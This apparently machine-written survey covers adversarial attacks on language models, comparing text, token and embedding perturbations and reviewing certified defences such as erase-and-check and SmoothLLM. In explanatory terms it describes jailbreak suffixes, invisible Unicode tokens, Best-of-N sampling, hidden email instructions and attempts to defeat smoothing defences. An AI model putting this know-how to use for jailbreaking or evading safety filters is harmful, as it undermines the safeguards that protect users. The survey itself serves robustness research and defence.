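# Adversarial attacks on language models when the input must be valid text, compared with continuous perturbations

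## How text reaches a language model and what an attacker can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their developers have trained further to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a trained model misbehave by giving it an input built for that purpose. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse.

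The first such attacks on text targeted classifiers, programs that sort a text into categories such as "positive review" and "negative review". In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi and colleagues made classifiers err by swapping single characters. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues did the same by replacing words with near-synonyms. In 2023, researchers turned to safety-trained chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found the existing text attacks too weak to break such models reliably. Later that year, Zou and colleagues published a much stronger attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

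GCG attacks a model through its input text, while other attacks directly alter numbers inside the model, which no one can do just by typing. The easiest way to see the difference is to follow one harmless sentence through the model.

### From typed characters to output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer converts a typed string into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's own tokenizer, uses the 18-character sample "tiktoken is great!". The tokenizer for GPT-4o mini splits it into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Their numbers in the vocabulary are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The tokenizer for GPT-4 also produces six tokens, but it splits the first word into "t", "ik" and "token".

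The cuts look odd because an algorithm makes them. Sebastian Raschka describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges adjacent pairs that occur often in a large body of text. This leaves common words whole and rare ones in fragments.

A person at a keyboard can directly change only the characters. This affects the tokens indirectly, and sometimes greatly, because deleting one letter can change how a whole word is split into tokens. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that character edits are inconvenient in practice because they are likely to change the number of tokens, whereas swapping one token for another never does.

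Someone who can give the model token numbers directly, without going through the tokenizer, has more freedom. The vocabulary contains single letters, so the eight tokens "t", "i", "k", "t", "o", "k", "e", "n" spell "tiktoken", but the tokenizer will never produce that sequence for the string. The one sequence it does produce is the string's canonical tokenization.

Before the model runs, the chat software adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. It usually also puts a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the message. In OpenAI's sample code for counting the tokens in a conversation, every message adds three extra tokens, and three more at the end prime the reply. Carlini and colleagues write the complete input as $P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post}$, where the attacker controls only $X$ and so cannot change the last tokens before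 the reply. They note that earlier work assumed the attacker controlled those tokens, which makes an attack much easier.

Next the model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. An embedding is often several thousand numbers long. The sample sentence is now six of these vectors, plus those for the wrapping. Anyone running the model on their own machine can overwrite these vectors with other numbers, and the later layers will do the same arithmetic on them whether or not they came from the table.

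Those layers repeatedly combine the vectors, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. The owner of the files can also interfere at this stage by altering the vectors between layers, changing the rule for picking tokens, or writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue.

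### The sets of changes an attack may make

A perturbation set is the collection of all changed inputs that an attacker may use. Any claim that a model is "robust" is relative to a perturbation set, even if the set is unstated. Four perturbation sets matter here.

**Character edits.** Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use the Levenshtein distance $d_{lev}$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo". The perturbation set around a string $S$ is then

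$$\mathcal{S}_k(S) = \{S' : d_{lev}(S, S') \le k\},$$

all strings within $k$ edits. For the 18-character sample and the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, their upper bound comes to 3,552 strings for one edit and about 14 million for two. An attacker can try every single edit. Trying every combination of ten is hopeless.

In a suffix attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a block of $m$ tokens, which need not mean anything or resemble any other text. The block can be any element of $\mathcal{V}^m$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $m = 10$, there are $10^{50}$ possible blocks.

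This definition treats the request and the suffix as if the tokenizer handled them separately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* writes this assumption as an equation in its account of GCG. A real tokenizer handles the joined string. If the request ends in "great" and the suffix begins with "er", the joined text contains "greater", which may well be one token. In that case, the model never receives the token sequence that the attacker planned. So $\mathcal{V}^m$ contains some blocks that no typed text can produce. A token sequence is called reachable if some typed string produces it when the whole conversation is tokenized.

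**Embeddings within a radius.** Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, leave the tokens alone and shift their vectors. Write $E(v_i)$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token. The attacker may replace it with $E(v_i) + \delta_i$ for any $\delta_i$ whose length is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

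Their radii are small, between 0.05 and 0.1 relative to the average size of an embedding. Each ball contains infinitely many points, but it adds no new tokens and may not contain the embedding of any other real token.

**Unconstrained embeddings.** *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on how far an attacker can move the embedding vectors. The attacker can move all of them at once, and the resulting vectors don't correspond to words.

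These sets cannot be ordered from weak to strong. Unconstrained embeddings include every token block of the same length, because each token has an embedding. The small ball does not include these blocks, so a model could resist every shift inside the ball and still fail against a ten-token suffix.

Working with embeddings takes less computation than working with tokens. Finding a good token block means searching a huge discrete set, while an attacker can adjust a vector of real numbers by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change most increases the attacker's objective. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason for training models against shifted embeddings instead of real jailbreaks.

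### Why the small changes of image research have no direct counterpart

The radius $\epsilon$ comes from image research, where it has a clear meaning. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the values in a photograph by 0.007 on the values' scale, or about one level. The image classifier GoogLeNet then gave a different answer, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

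They explain this arithmetically. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $a$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the sum by $\epsilon a n$. Even when $\epsilon$ is too small to notice, this increase can be large because $n$ can be very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has about 150,000 values.

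Text does not allow such tiny changes. There is nothing halfway between "film" and "films", and a sentence has perhaps twenty words to change. Alzantot and colleagues observed in 2018 that every change to a text is perceptible and that replacing one word can drastically alter the meaning. Replacing each word with a neighbour in embedding space does not help, because the resulting sentence is badly constructed. A successful edit can still be so small that a reader can see it but might not mind it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

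Some text edits are invisible to people but still make a large change to the model's input. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that some Unicode characters display nothing on screen but still become tokens, which the model processes like any other tokens.

Invisibility probably doesn't matter much for jailbreaks. In image research, if nobody can see the change to a picture of a panda, the correct label is still "panda" and the classifier's new answer is wrong. With a jailbreak, the request itself determines that the correct response is a refusal. Carlini and colleagues note that a malicious user typing into a chatbot has no need for stealth. A third party who hides instructions in an email for someone's assistant to process may face stricter limits. Definitions from image research persist, though. *Evaluating and Improving the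 Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, still describes adversarial attacks in terms of small perturbations that people often cannot perceive.

### Threat models, access and the measurement of success

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Image researchers settled early on one standard, the $\epsilon$-ball. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaks, which range from gibberish suffixes to humanlike persuasion and which researchers score on different measures. Schwinn and colleagues say a threat model for language models should specify, among other things, the system prompt, the part of the input under attack, the number of tokens the attacker may modify, and whether the attack acts on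 text or embeddings.

The limits on an attacker's edits can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Morris and colleagues kept the search procedure of a synonym-swapping attack on classifiers and changed only how strictly its edits had to preserve meaning and grammar. Under the stricter requirement, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from the perturbation set. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, as anyone can with a downloaded open-weight model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. An attacker with white-box access may still be limited to text. Boreiko and colleagues let their attacker use the weights to search, but the finished attack must be text, and the attacker may not remove the system prompt, alter the chat markers or write the start of the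 reply. This is realistic because a person can compute a string on one machine and type it into another.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack gets the unwanted output. Counting successes is trivial for a classifier, but for a chat model someone has to decide whether each reply really complies with the request. When there are thousands of replies, a program called a judge usually does this instead. It takes the reply and the original request and returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

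Automatic judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under attack, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, about 22%, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not ask whether the instructions would work. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the selection contains only replies that one judge had flagged and leaves out the many plain refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found higher agreement in its two comparisons, where the judge from the HarmBench test suite matched human labels on 82% and 90% of replies.

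Even a good judge can inflate an attack's success rate when the attack gets many tries. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would produce about ten false flags over 10,000 tries. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for such errors and the lowest afterwards.

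Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding attack to push a model towards an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", but the model sometimes then repeated one phrase over and over. A test that checks only the opening would count this as a success. Comparing an embedding attack with a typed one makes sense only if the same judge scores the full replies to both.

### From embeddings back to text

If no choice of $m$ embeddings could break a model, no block of $m$ typed tokens could break it either, because every such block is one of those choices. But a successful attack on embeddings doesn't guarantee that a typed attack exists, because it produces vectors and a person at a keyboard can only enter characters. An attacker can round each vector to the nearest real token, but *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that rounding often moves the vectors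 so far that the attack fails. Even then, a quite different block of tokens might still break the model.

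## How much control each kind of input gives an attacker

### Each set of inputs lies inside the next

A fair comparison of typed text, tokens and embeddings gives the attacker the same $m$ positions in each case, such as a slot after the request, and holds everything else fixed. Let $\mathcal{R}_m$ be the blocks of $m$ tokens that some typed string can put in that slot, and let $d$ be the number of values in one embedding. Then

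$$E(\mathcal{R}_m) \subset E(\mathcal{V}^m) \subset \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}.$$

The left set contains the embeddings of reachable blocks. The middle set adds blocks that no typing produces, such as ordinary words split into tokens in unusual ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) studies attacks of this kind, which keep the text and change only how it splits into tokens. The right set contains every possible block of $m$ vectors. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes each token as a corner of a hypercube, and the embedding table maps these corners to scattered points in a continuous space. An attacker who controls embeddings can use any point in that space, including those that an attacker limited to tokens cannot reach.

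*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which tuned vectors to improve a model's performance on writing tasks, ranks token prompts as giving the least control over the model, tuned embeddings more, and vectors set at every layer the most.

If $s(z)$ measures how well an input $z$ serves the attacker, the best achievable score can only stay the same or rise as the set grows:

$$\max_{z \in E(\mathcal{R}_m)} s(z) \;\le\; \max_{z \in E(\mathcal{V}^m)} s(z) \;\le\; \sup_{z \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}} s(z).$$

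Measured success rates may not follow this order, because an experiment reports the best input its search found, which may be far from the best that exists. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best token prompt of limited length is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so we can't infer from it how hard the search is on any particular chat model. A good token search can still beat a poor embedding search. When a token attack scores higher, the embedding search has missed a better input, because it could have chosen the embeddings of the winning tokens.

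The inequality also doesn't cover the small $\epsilon$-balls that Xhonneux and colleagues use in training. These balls contain only shifted versions of the prompt's existing vectors, so they exclude attacks that add a suffix, whatever the radius. A defender could append a placeholder suffix and allow shifts there too, but the radius would then have to be large enough to reach from one token's vector to another's.

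A small continuous perturbation of a token's embedding usually can't turn it into another token's embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any single coordinate as the distance. The closest pair was 0.030 apart, and the median nearest-neighbour distance was 0.106. The paper's smallest perturbation radius was 0.001, so a ball of that size around any token contains no other token.

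Some models have token embeddings that are closer together. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in Qwen2.5-7B the same word with and without a leading space often has two nearby embeddings. Swapping one for the other hardly changes the output, so a perturbation ball that covers such pairs still leaves out most of what a token attacker can do.

The wide spacing also helps explain why rounding an attack's vectors to real tokens tends to make the attack fail. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that vectors tuned to help a model with a task also lose their entire benefit after rounding.

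### Counting bits

The inclusions show which set is larger but not by how much. One way to measure that is in bits, where $b$ bits distinguish $2^b$ possibilities. A token from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries $\log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6$ bits, so a 20-token suffix carries about 312. An embedding of 512 numbers at 16 bits each carries $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits, as much as 525 tokens. (Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, prints $2^{2048}$ for the number of values such a vector can take. The correct figure is $2^{8192}$.)

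Requiring the suffix to read as natural prose lowers the token figure further. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated how much information English carries by having a person guess a text letter by letter. Given the preceding 100 characters, the person's first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon used the number of guesses needed to estimate between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or about one bit, but warned of considerable sampling error. Twenty tokens of English are roughly 80 characters, so they carry perhaps 80 bits instead of 312.

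This is only an estimate, because Shannon measured typical English, using literary prose without punctuation or capitals, and an attacker may write odd sentences that are still grammatical. The attacker can also write more text. At one bit per character, a paragraph of about 55 words has the same 312 bits as the 20-token gibberish suffix.

The number of inputs available to an attacker limits how many different outputs they can force. Suppose the model always picks its most probable next token, so that each input has exactly one output. An attacker who controls $a$ tokens then has $|\mathcal{V}|^a$ inputs, where $|\mathcal{V}| = 50{,}304$ is the vocabulary size, and can produce at most that many different outputs. There are $|\mathcal{V}|^t$ possible outputs of length $t$. If a target is drawn at random and is one token longer than the attacker's block, the chance that any block produces it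 is therefore at most 1 in 50,304, however good the search is. By the same argument, an attacker who controls one 512-number embedding can dictate at most about 524 random tokens.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers using token prompts of limited length. They contrast this with earlier proofs that continuous prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset.

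In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use the model's arithmetic to derive a limit on how much an attacker can control one attention layer, the part of a transformer that mixes information between positions. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from what the attacker wants, adding $k$ vectors to the input cannot cancel the push. The amount they can cancel grows in proportion to $k$ and also grows with the length of the longest vector allowed. The theorem therefore limits attacks that use token embeddings, which have a maximum length because the vocabulary is finite, but not attacks that use unconstrained embeddings.

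### Fort's scaling law

Fort measured how much control an attacker gets in practice, which these limits do not determine. Fort tried to dictate a model's output word for word. Each trial began with a context of random tokens and a target of $t$ further random tokens. Fort then used 300 gradient steps to adjust the vectors of the first $a$ context tokens, just after the embedding layer. The attack succeeded only if the model, always picking the most probable token, produced the exact target.

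Short targets nearly always worked and long ones nearly always failed. Fort took the length at which half the attacks succeeded, called it $t_{\max}$, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of attacked positions:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The attack multiplier, a constant $\kappa$, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by changing one vector. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model.

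Fort also checked the law with less than one full vector. In some runs the attacker could change only a fraction $f$ of each vector's numbers, and in others the same change had to produce $n$ different targets after $n$ different contexts. The measured lengths followed

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n},$$

so halving the controllable numbers cost about as much as doubling the targets. Distance mattered surprisingly little. In Pythia-70M, up to 100 unrelated tokens between the attacked vector and the output made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens one vector still dictated about eight.

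Fort explains the law with the bit count. Suppose the attacker must control $\chi$ input bits to fix one output bit. With vectors of $d$ numbers at $p$ bits each,

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}.$$

For Pythia-70M, $\kappa$ was 24.2, which gives $\chi = 8{,}192 / (24.2 \times 15.6) \approx 21.7$. If $\chi$ were the same for all models, $\kappa$ would depend only on embedding size, numerical precision and vocabulary. The largest of the five Pythia models had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but $\chi$ stayed between 15 and 25, which Fort calls remarkably constant.

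The other models fit less well. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two small Microsoft models, had values of 49 and 27 even though they have the same embedding size and vocabulary. The difference must come from something else, presumably training.

Fort then attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens. The search went through the first $a$ positions of a 40-token context in order. At each position, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most probable, without revisiting earlier positions. Reaching a 50% success rate took 11.7 attack tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort's combined estimate is $\kappa_{\text{token}} \approx 0.12$, or about eight input tokens for each output token.

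One attacked vector controlled as much output as roughly 200 attacked tokens. The value of $\kappa_{\text{token}}/\kappa$ predicted from the bit count is $15.6 / 8{,}192 \approx 0.002$, and the measured ratio was 0.005. Tokens were more efficient per bit, at 8.3 input bits per output bit against 21.7 for vectors. Fort attributes this to the model having learned from tokens and never having seen arbitrary vectors in training. That seems plausible, but the token measurements come from three target lengths in one very small model, and the one-token result is well off the line through the other two.

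### Later tests of the law

Just over a year later, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran what amounts to a larger test. Their interest was compression. They placed one or more trainable vectors before a text, left the model's weights alone, and optimised the vectors for up to 5,000 steps until the model could reproduce the text. Some texts came from books and fan fiction, and others were strings of random dictionary words. Their threshold was 99% of tokens correct, with the model seeing the correct preceding tokens at each step, so their numbers are not strictly comparable with Fort's. For the Pythia models they still come out close, except at 160M:

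| Model | Embedding size | Fort: random tokens per vector ($\kappa$) | Kuratov and colleagues: random-word tokens from one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 141 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | not tested | 792 |

The number of tokens reproduced grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, nearly its maximum context. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, although its growth was somewhat less than linear.

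Fort's constant varies between models. Six models with 2,048-number embeddings stored anywhere from 116 to 382 random-word tokens in one vector. If we apply Fort's formula to the extra tokens that the vector let each model predict, Pythia-1.4B needs about 14 input bits per output bit and Llama-3.1-8B only about 6. Newer models generally use the space better, and Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pre-training is the reason. An attacker with access to a modern model's embeddings therefore probably has more control than Fort's numbers imply.

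They also found that a target's difficulty depends on its cross-entropy rather than its length in tokens. Cross-entropy here is the total number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. One vector could make a model reproduce a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy was below a threshold specific to that model. A good model predicts natural prose better than random words, so Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector but only 792 tokens of random words. For Pythia-1.4B the difference was small, 160 tokens against 139, which fits Fort's remark that early trials with natural text changed little.

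### Tokenization as a defence

Fort concludes that tokenization is in some sense "a very powerful defense against adversarial attacks", because it removes most of the space an attacker could search. This is right for an attacker who must make the model output an exact sequence of random tokens. By the counting argument, such an attacker can dictate at most about one output token per input token, whereas an attacker using a single vector in Pythia-70M could dictate 24. A perfect token search could shrink the 200-fold gap, but not below about 24-fold.

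It is hard to tell how much of the gap came from Fort's weak search. Bhargava and colleagues used a stronger search, with GCG for all but the shortest prompts, on models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They put up to ten chosen tokens before a passage from Wikipedia and tried to make a given token the model's top prediction. On Falcon-7B, they succeeded for 46% of targets drawn at random from the vocabulary. Fort needed 11.7 tokens to reach 50% on a far smaller model. The two results are close, but the contexts and models differ too much for a clean comparison. Search methods have also improved since, and failing to find a prompt does not show that none exists.

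The choice of target made a much larger difference. With the same ten-token limit, Bhargava and colleagues got Falcon-7B to output 89% of targets chosen from the 75 tokens that were already most probable. The figure was 97% when the target was the word that actually came next in the passage, but many of those words were presumably the model's most probable output already.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, found a similar contrast with longer targets. They used GCG to search for the shortest prompt that makes a Pythia model output a given string exactly. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string, as the counting argument predicts. For famous quotations, they found a shorter prompt 47% of the time with Pythia-1.4B. They never found one for sentences from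 news articles published after the model's training, so ordinary fluency was not enough.

A jailbreak requires much less control than any of these tests, because the attacker doesn't need a particular string and will accept any of an enormous number of compliant answers. The relevant quantity is therefore the probability that the model complies at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a model complies with some request once in a million tries. To make compliance the expected result, the attacker must overcome about 20 bits of improbability. At Fort's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, that takes about 166 bits, or 11 tokens. Dictating 20 random tokens at the same rate would take 166 tokens. By this estimate, an ordinary suffix is easily long enough for a jailbreak but far too short for exact dictation.

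That calculation uses a rate measured on a 70-million-parameter model that was not trained to refuse requests. Safety training makes compliance less likely, which raises the number of bits needed, and it may also change the rate. Neither Fort nor Kuratov and colleagues tested refusals, so their results don't establish how well tokenization protects a chat model.

Schwarzschild and colleagues come somewhat closer in a small demonstration on Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model. Adding two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quotation made the model give a particular 16-word quotation. When they added a system prompt telling the model not to give famous quotations, it refused despite the two tokens. They then searched again and found another token sequence of nearly the same length that brought the quotation back.

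## What can be proved about robustness to text edits

An attack may still exist even when a search fails to find one. A certificate is a proof that no input in a given perturbation set changes the model's decision. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input in the set. This is possible in principle for text, because there are finitely many ways to make a few edits, but not for a ball of embeddings, which contains infinitely many points.

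### Checking every edit

If each character in a 100-character string can be any of the 95 printable ASCII characters, the string has $100 \times 94 = 9{,}400$ single substitutions and $\binom{100}{2} \times 94^2$, or about 43.7 million, double substitutions. At a thousand checks per second, checking every single substitution takes nine seconds, every double substitution twelve hours, and every triple substitution about four years. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible values, far too many for any computer to check.

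Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, ran the exhaustive check on small classifiers. They also counted insertions and deletions as edits, so an item in AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, had up to 85,686 one-edit variants. Checking these took about half a minute per item, but checking all two-edit variants took too long to finish.

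### Bounds that cover many edits at once

Interval bound propagation avoids running most models on every variant. It starts with a box, which records the smallest and largest value that each number in a word's embedding takes over all allowed replacements. It then works out, layer by layer, the range that each output could take. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the lowest possible output is

$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b,$$

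where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper edges of the box, and $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of $W$. If the correct class still wins in the worst case, no combination of allowed replacements can change the decision.

The box also contains points that aren't words. Suppose "film" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5) and its only allowed synonym, "movie", has (0.4, 0.3). A classifier computes $3x + 2y$ and answers "positive" if the result is above 1.5. Both words are classified as positive, with scores of 1.6 and 1.8. But the point (0.2, 0.3) is also in the box and scores 1.2, so the proof fails even though no allowed text changes the answer.

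If any character may replace any other at any position, the box contains every string of that length and the method can prove nothing. Researchers have therefore mostly limited the method to substitutions from short lists of synonyms. It also needs a fixed number of positions, so it can't handle insertions or deletions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues included these edits by running the first layers on every one-edit variant, but this took slightly longer than the exhaustive check.

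Their own method, LipsLev, needs only one run. It measures edits by Levenshtein distance and computes an upper bound, $G$, on how much one edit can change the correct class's lead over another class. If the lead is $g$, the decision is safe for at least $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits. For example, a lead of 2.7 with $G = 1$ is safe for at least two edits. To find $G$, they bound how much each layer can amplify a difference in its input and multiply these bounds. During training, they divide each layer's output by its bound, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

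Their most accurate AG-News classifier got 74.8% of unedited items right. The table gives the share the classifier got right under the worst edit, as each method measured or proved it. Charmer is a character attack, so its figures are upper limits on the true share, while the last two rows give lower limits.

| Method | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 62.2% | 46.5% | 7.3 |
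| Checking every variant | 62.1% | ran out of time | 29 |
| Interval bounds | 29.1% | not possible | 32 |
| LipsLev | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.01 |

At one edit, the attack found almost every item that could be broken, and both proof methods certified far fewer items than were actually robust. Interval bounds sometimes do better than LipsLev. On two sets of film reviews, they certified roughly twice as many items at one edit.

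LipsLev also lowers accuracy. On the shorter film reviews, ordinary training gave classifiers with 86 to 89% accuracy but no certified items. With the layers rescaled, accuracy fell to between 63 and 67%, compared with about 56% for always giving the same answer.

These classifiers have one convolutional layer and take single characters as input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their proof does not extend to transformers, because tokenizers merge characters before they reach the model and a transformer has no finite $G$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such bounds, presents LipsLev in its section on certifying language models.

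### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

For chat models, researchers have mostly certified a safety filter that reads the request before the model does, which is much easier than certifying the model's reply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt.

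To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly $P$, so the filter flags it. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. For $d = 20$, 21 runs of the filter cover all $10^{94}$ possible suffixes.

This works because an attacker gains nothing by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so a single alarm is enough to block a prompt. Kumar and colleagues show that if a majority of the versions had to raise an alarm, the defense could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens.

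The certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which a defender can measure without running any attack. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose. With up to 20 tokens erased, Llama 2 let through 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT let through 98%. More erasures mean more chances for a false alarm, and Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell as $d$ grew.

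The test was probably easy. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard list of blunt one-sentence demands, and ChatGPT wrote the harmless ones, such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life. A filter can separate those two styles without being very good at detecting harm.

The running time depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker inserts one block anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions grows with $d$ times the prompt's length, and DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens freely, the number grows exponentially with $d$, and DistilBERT took 28 seconds for six tokens.

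The proof also assumes that the tokens of $P$ stay the same when the suffix is appended. If the tokenizer merges the end of $P$ with the start of the suffix, as in the earlier "greater" example, erasing whole tokens cannot recover $P$. Erasing characters instead would solve this problem but require more runs.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's decision on one input with its average decision on many randomly altered copies. SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), applies the idea to a chat model's replies. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in every copy, and gets a reply to each copy. A judge marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies that agree with the majority.

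They had noticed that GCG suffixes are fragile. Changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix cut the attack's success to below 1% for some kinds of change. Their guarantee turns this into an assumption: a suffix is $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever $k$ or more of its characters change, and only then. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. The defence then succeeds with probability

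$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters. If $k = 8$, the formula for $\alpha$ gives about 0.78, and using ten copies raises the defense's chance of success to about 99%. If the attacker finds a suffix that survives 16 changes, $\alpha$ and the defense's guaranteed chance of success are both zero.

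So the guarantee depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. Robey and colleagues tested an attack designed against SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the ordinary one, but this doesn't prove that no such attack could. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the attack success rate falls exponentially as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. It replaces the strict assumption with a weaker one, that after $k$ changes the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This fits the data better, but the data still come only from existing attacks.

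SmoothLLM requires $N$ replies for every prompt, and changing characters worsens replies to ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy.

A smoothing proof can do without any assumption about fragility. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, limit only the number of tokens $d$ that the attacker replaces. One version of their defence hides each token behind a mask with probability $\beta$ and then runs a safety filter. With probability $\beta^d$ the masks cover all the attacker's tokens, and the filter gets the same input as it would have without the attack. The proof assumes the worst in every other case. If a share $p_A$ of the masked copies of the original request look harmful, then after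 the attack the share is at least

$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, certifying two replaced tokens requires $p_A$ to be above 0.99, and certifying three requires it to be above 0.999.

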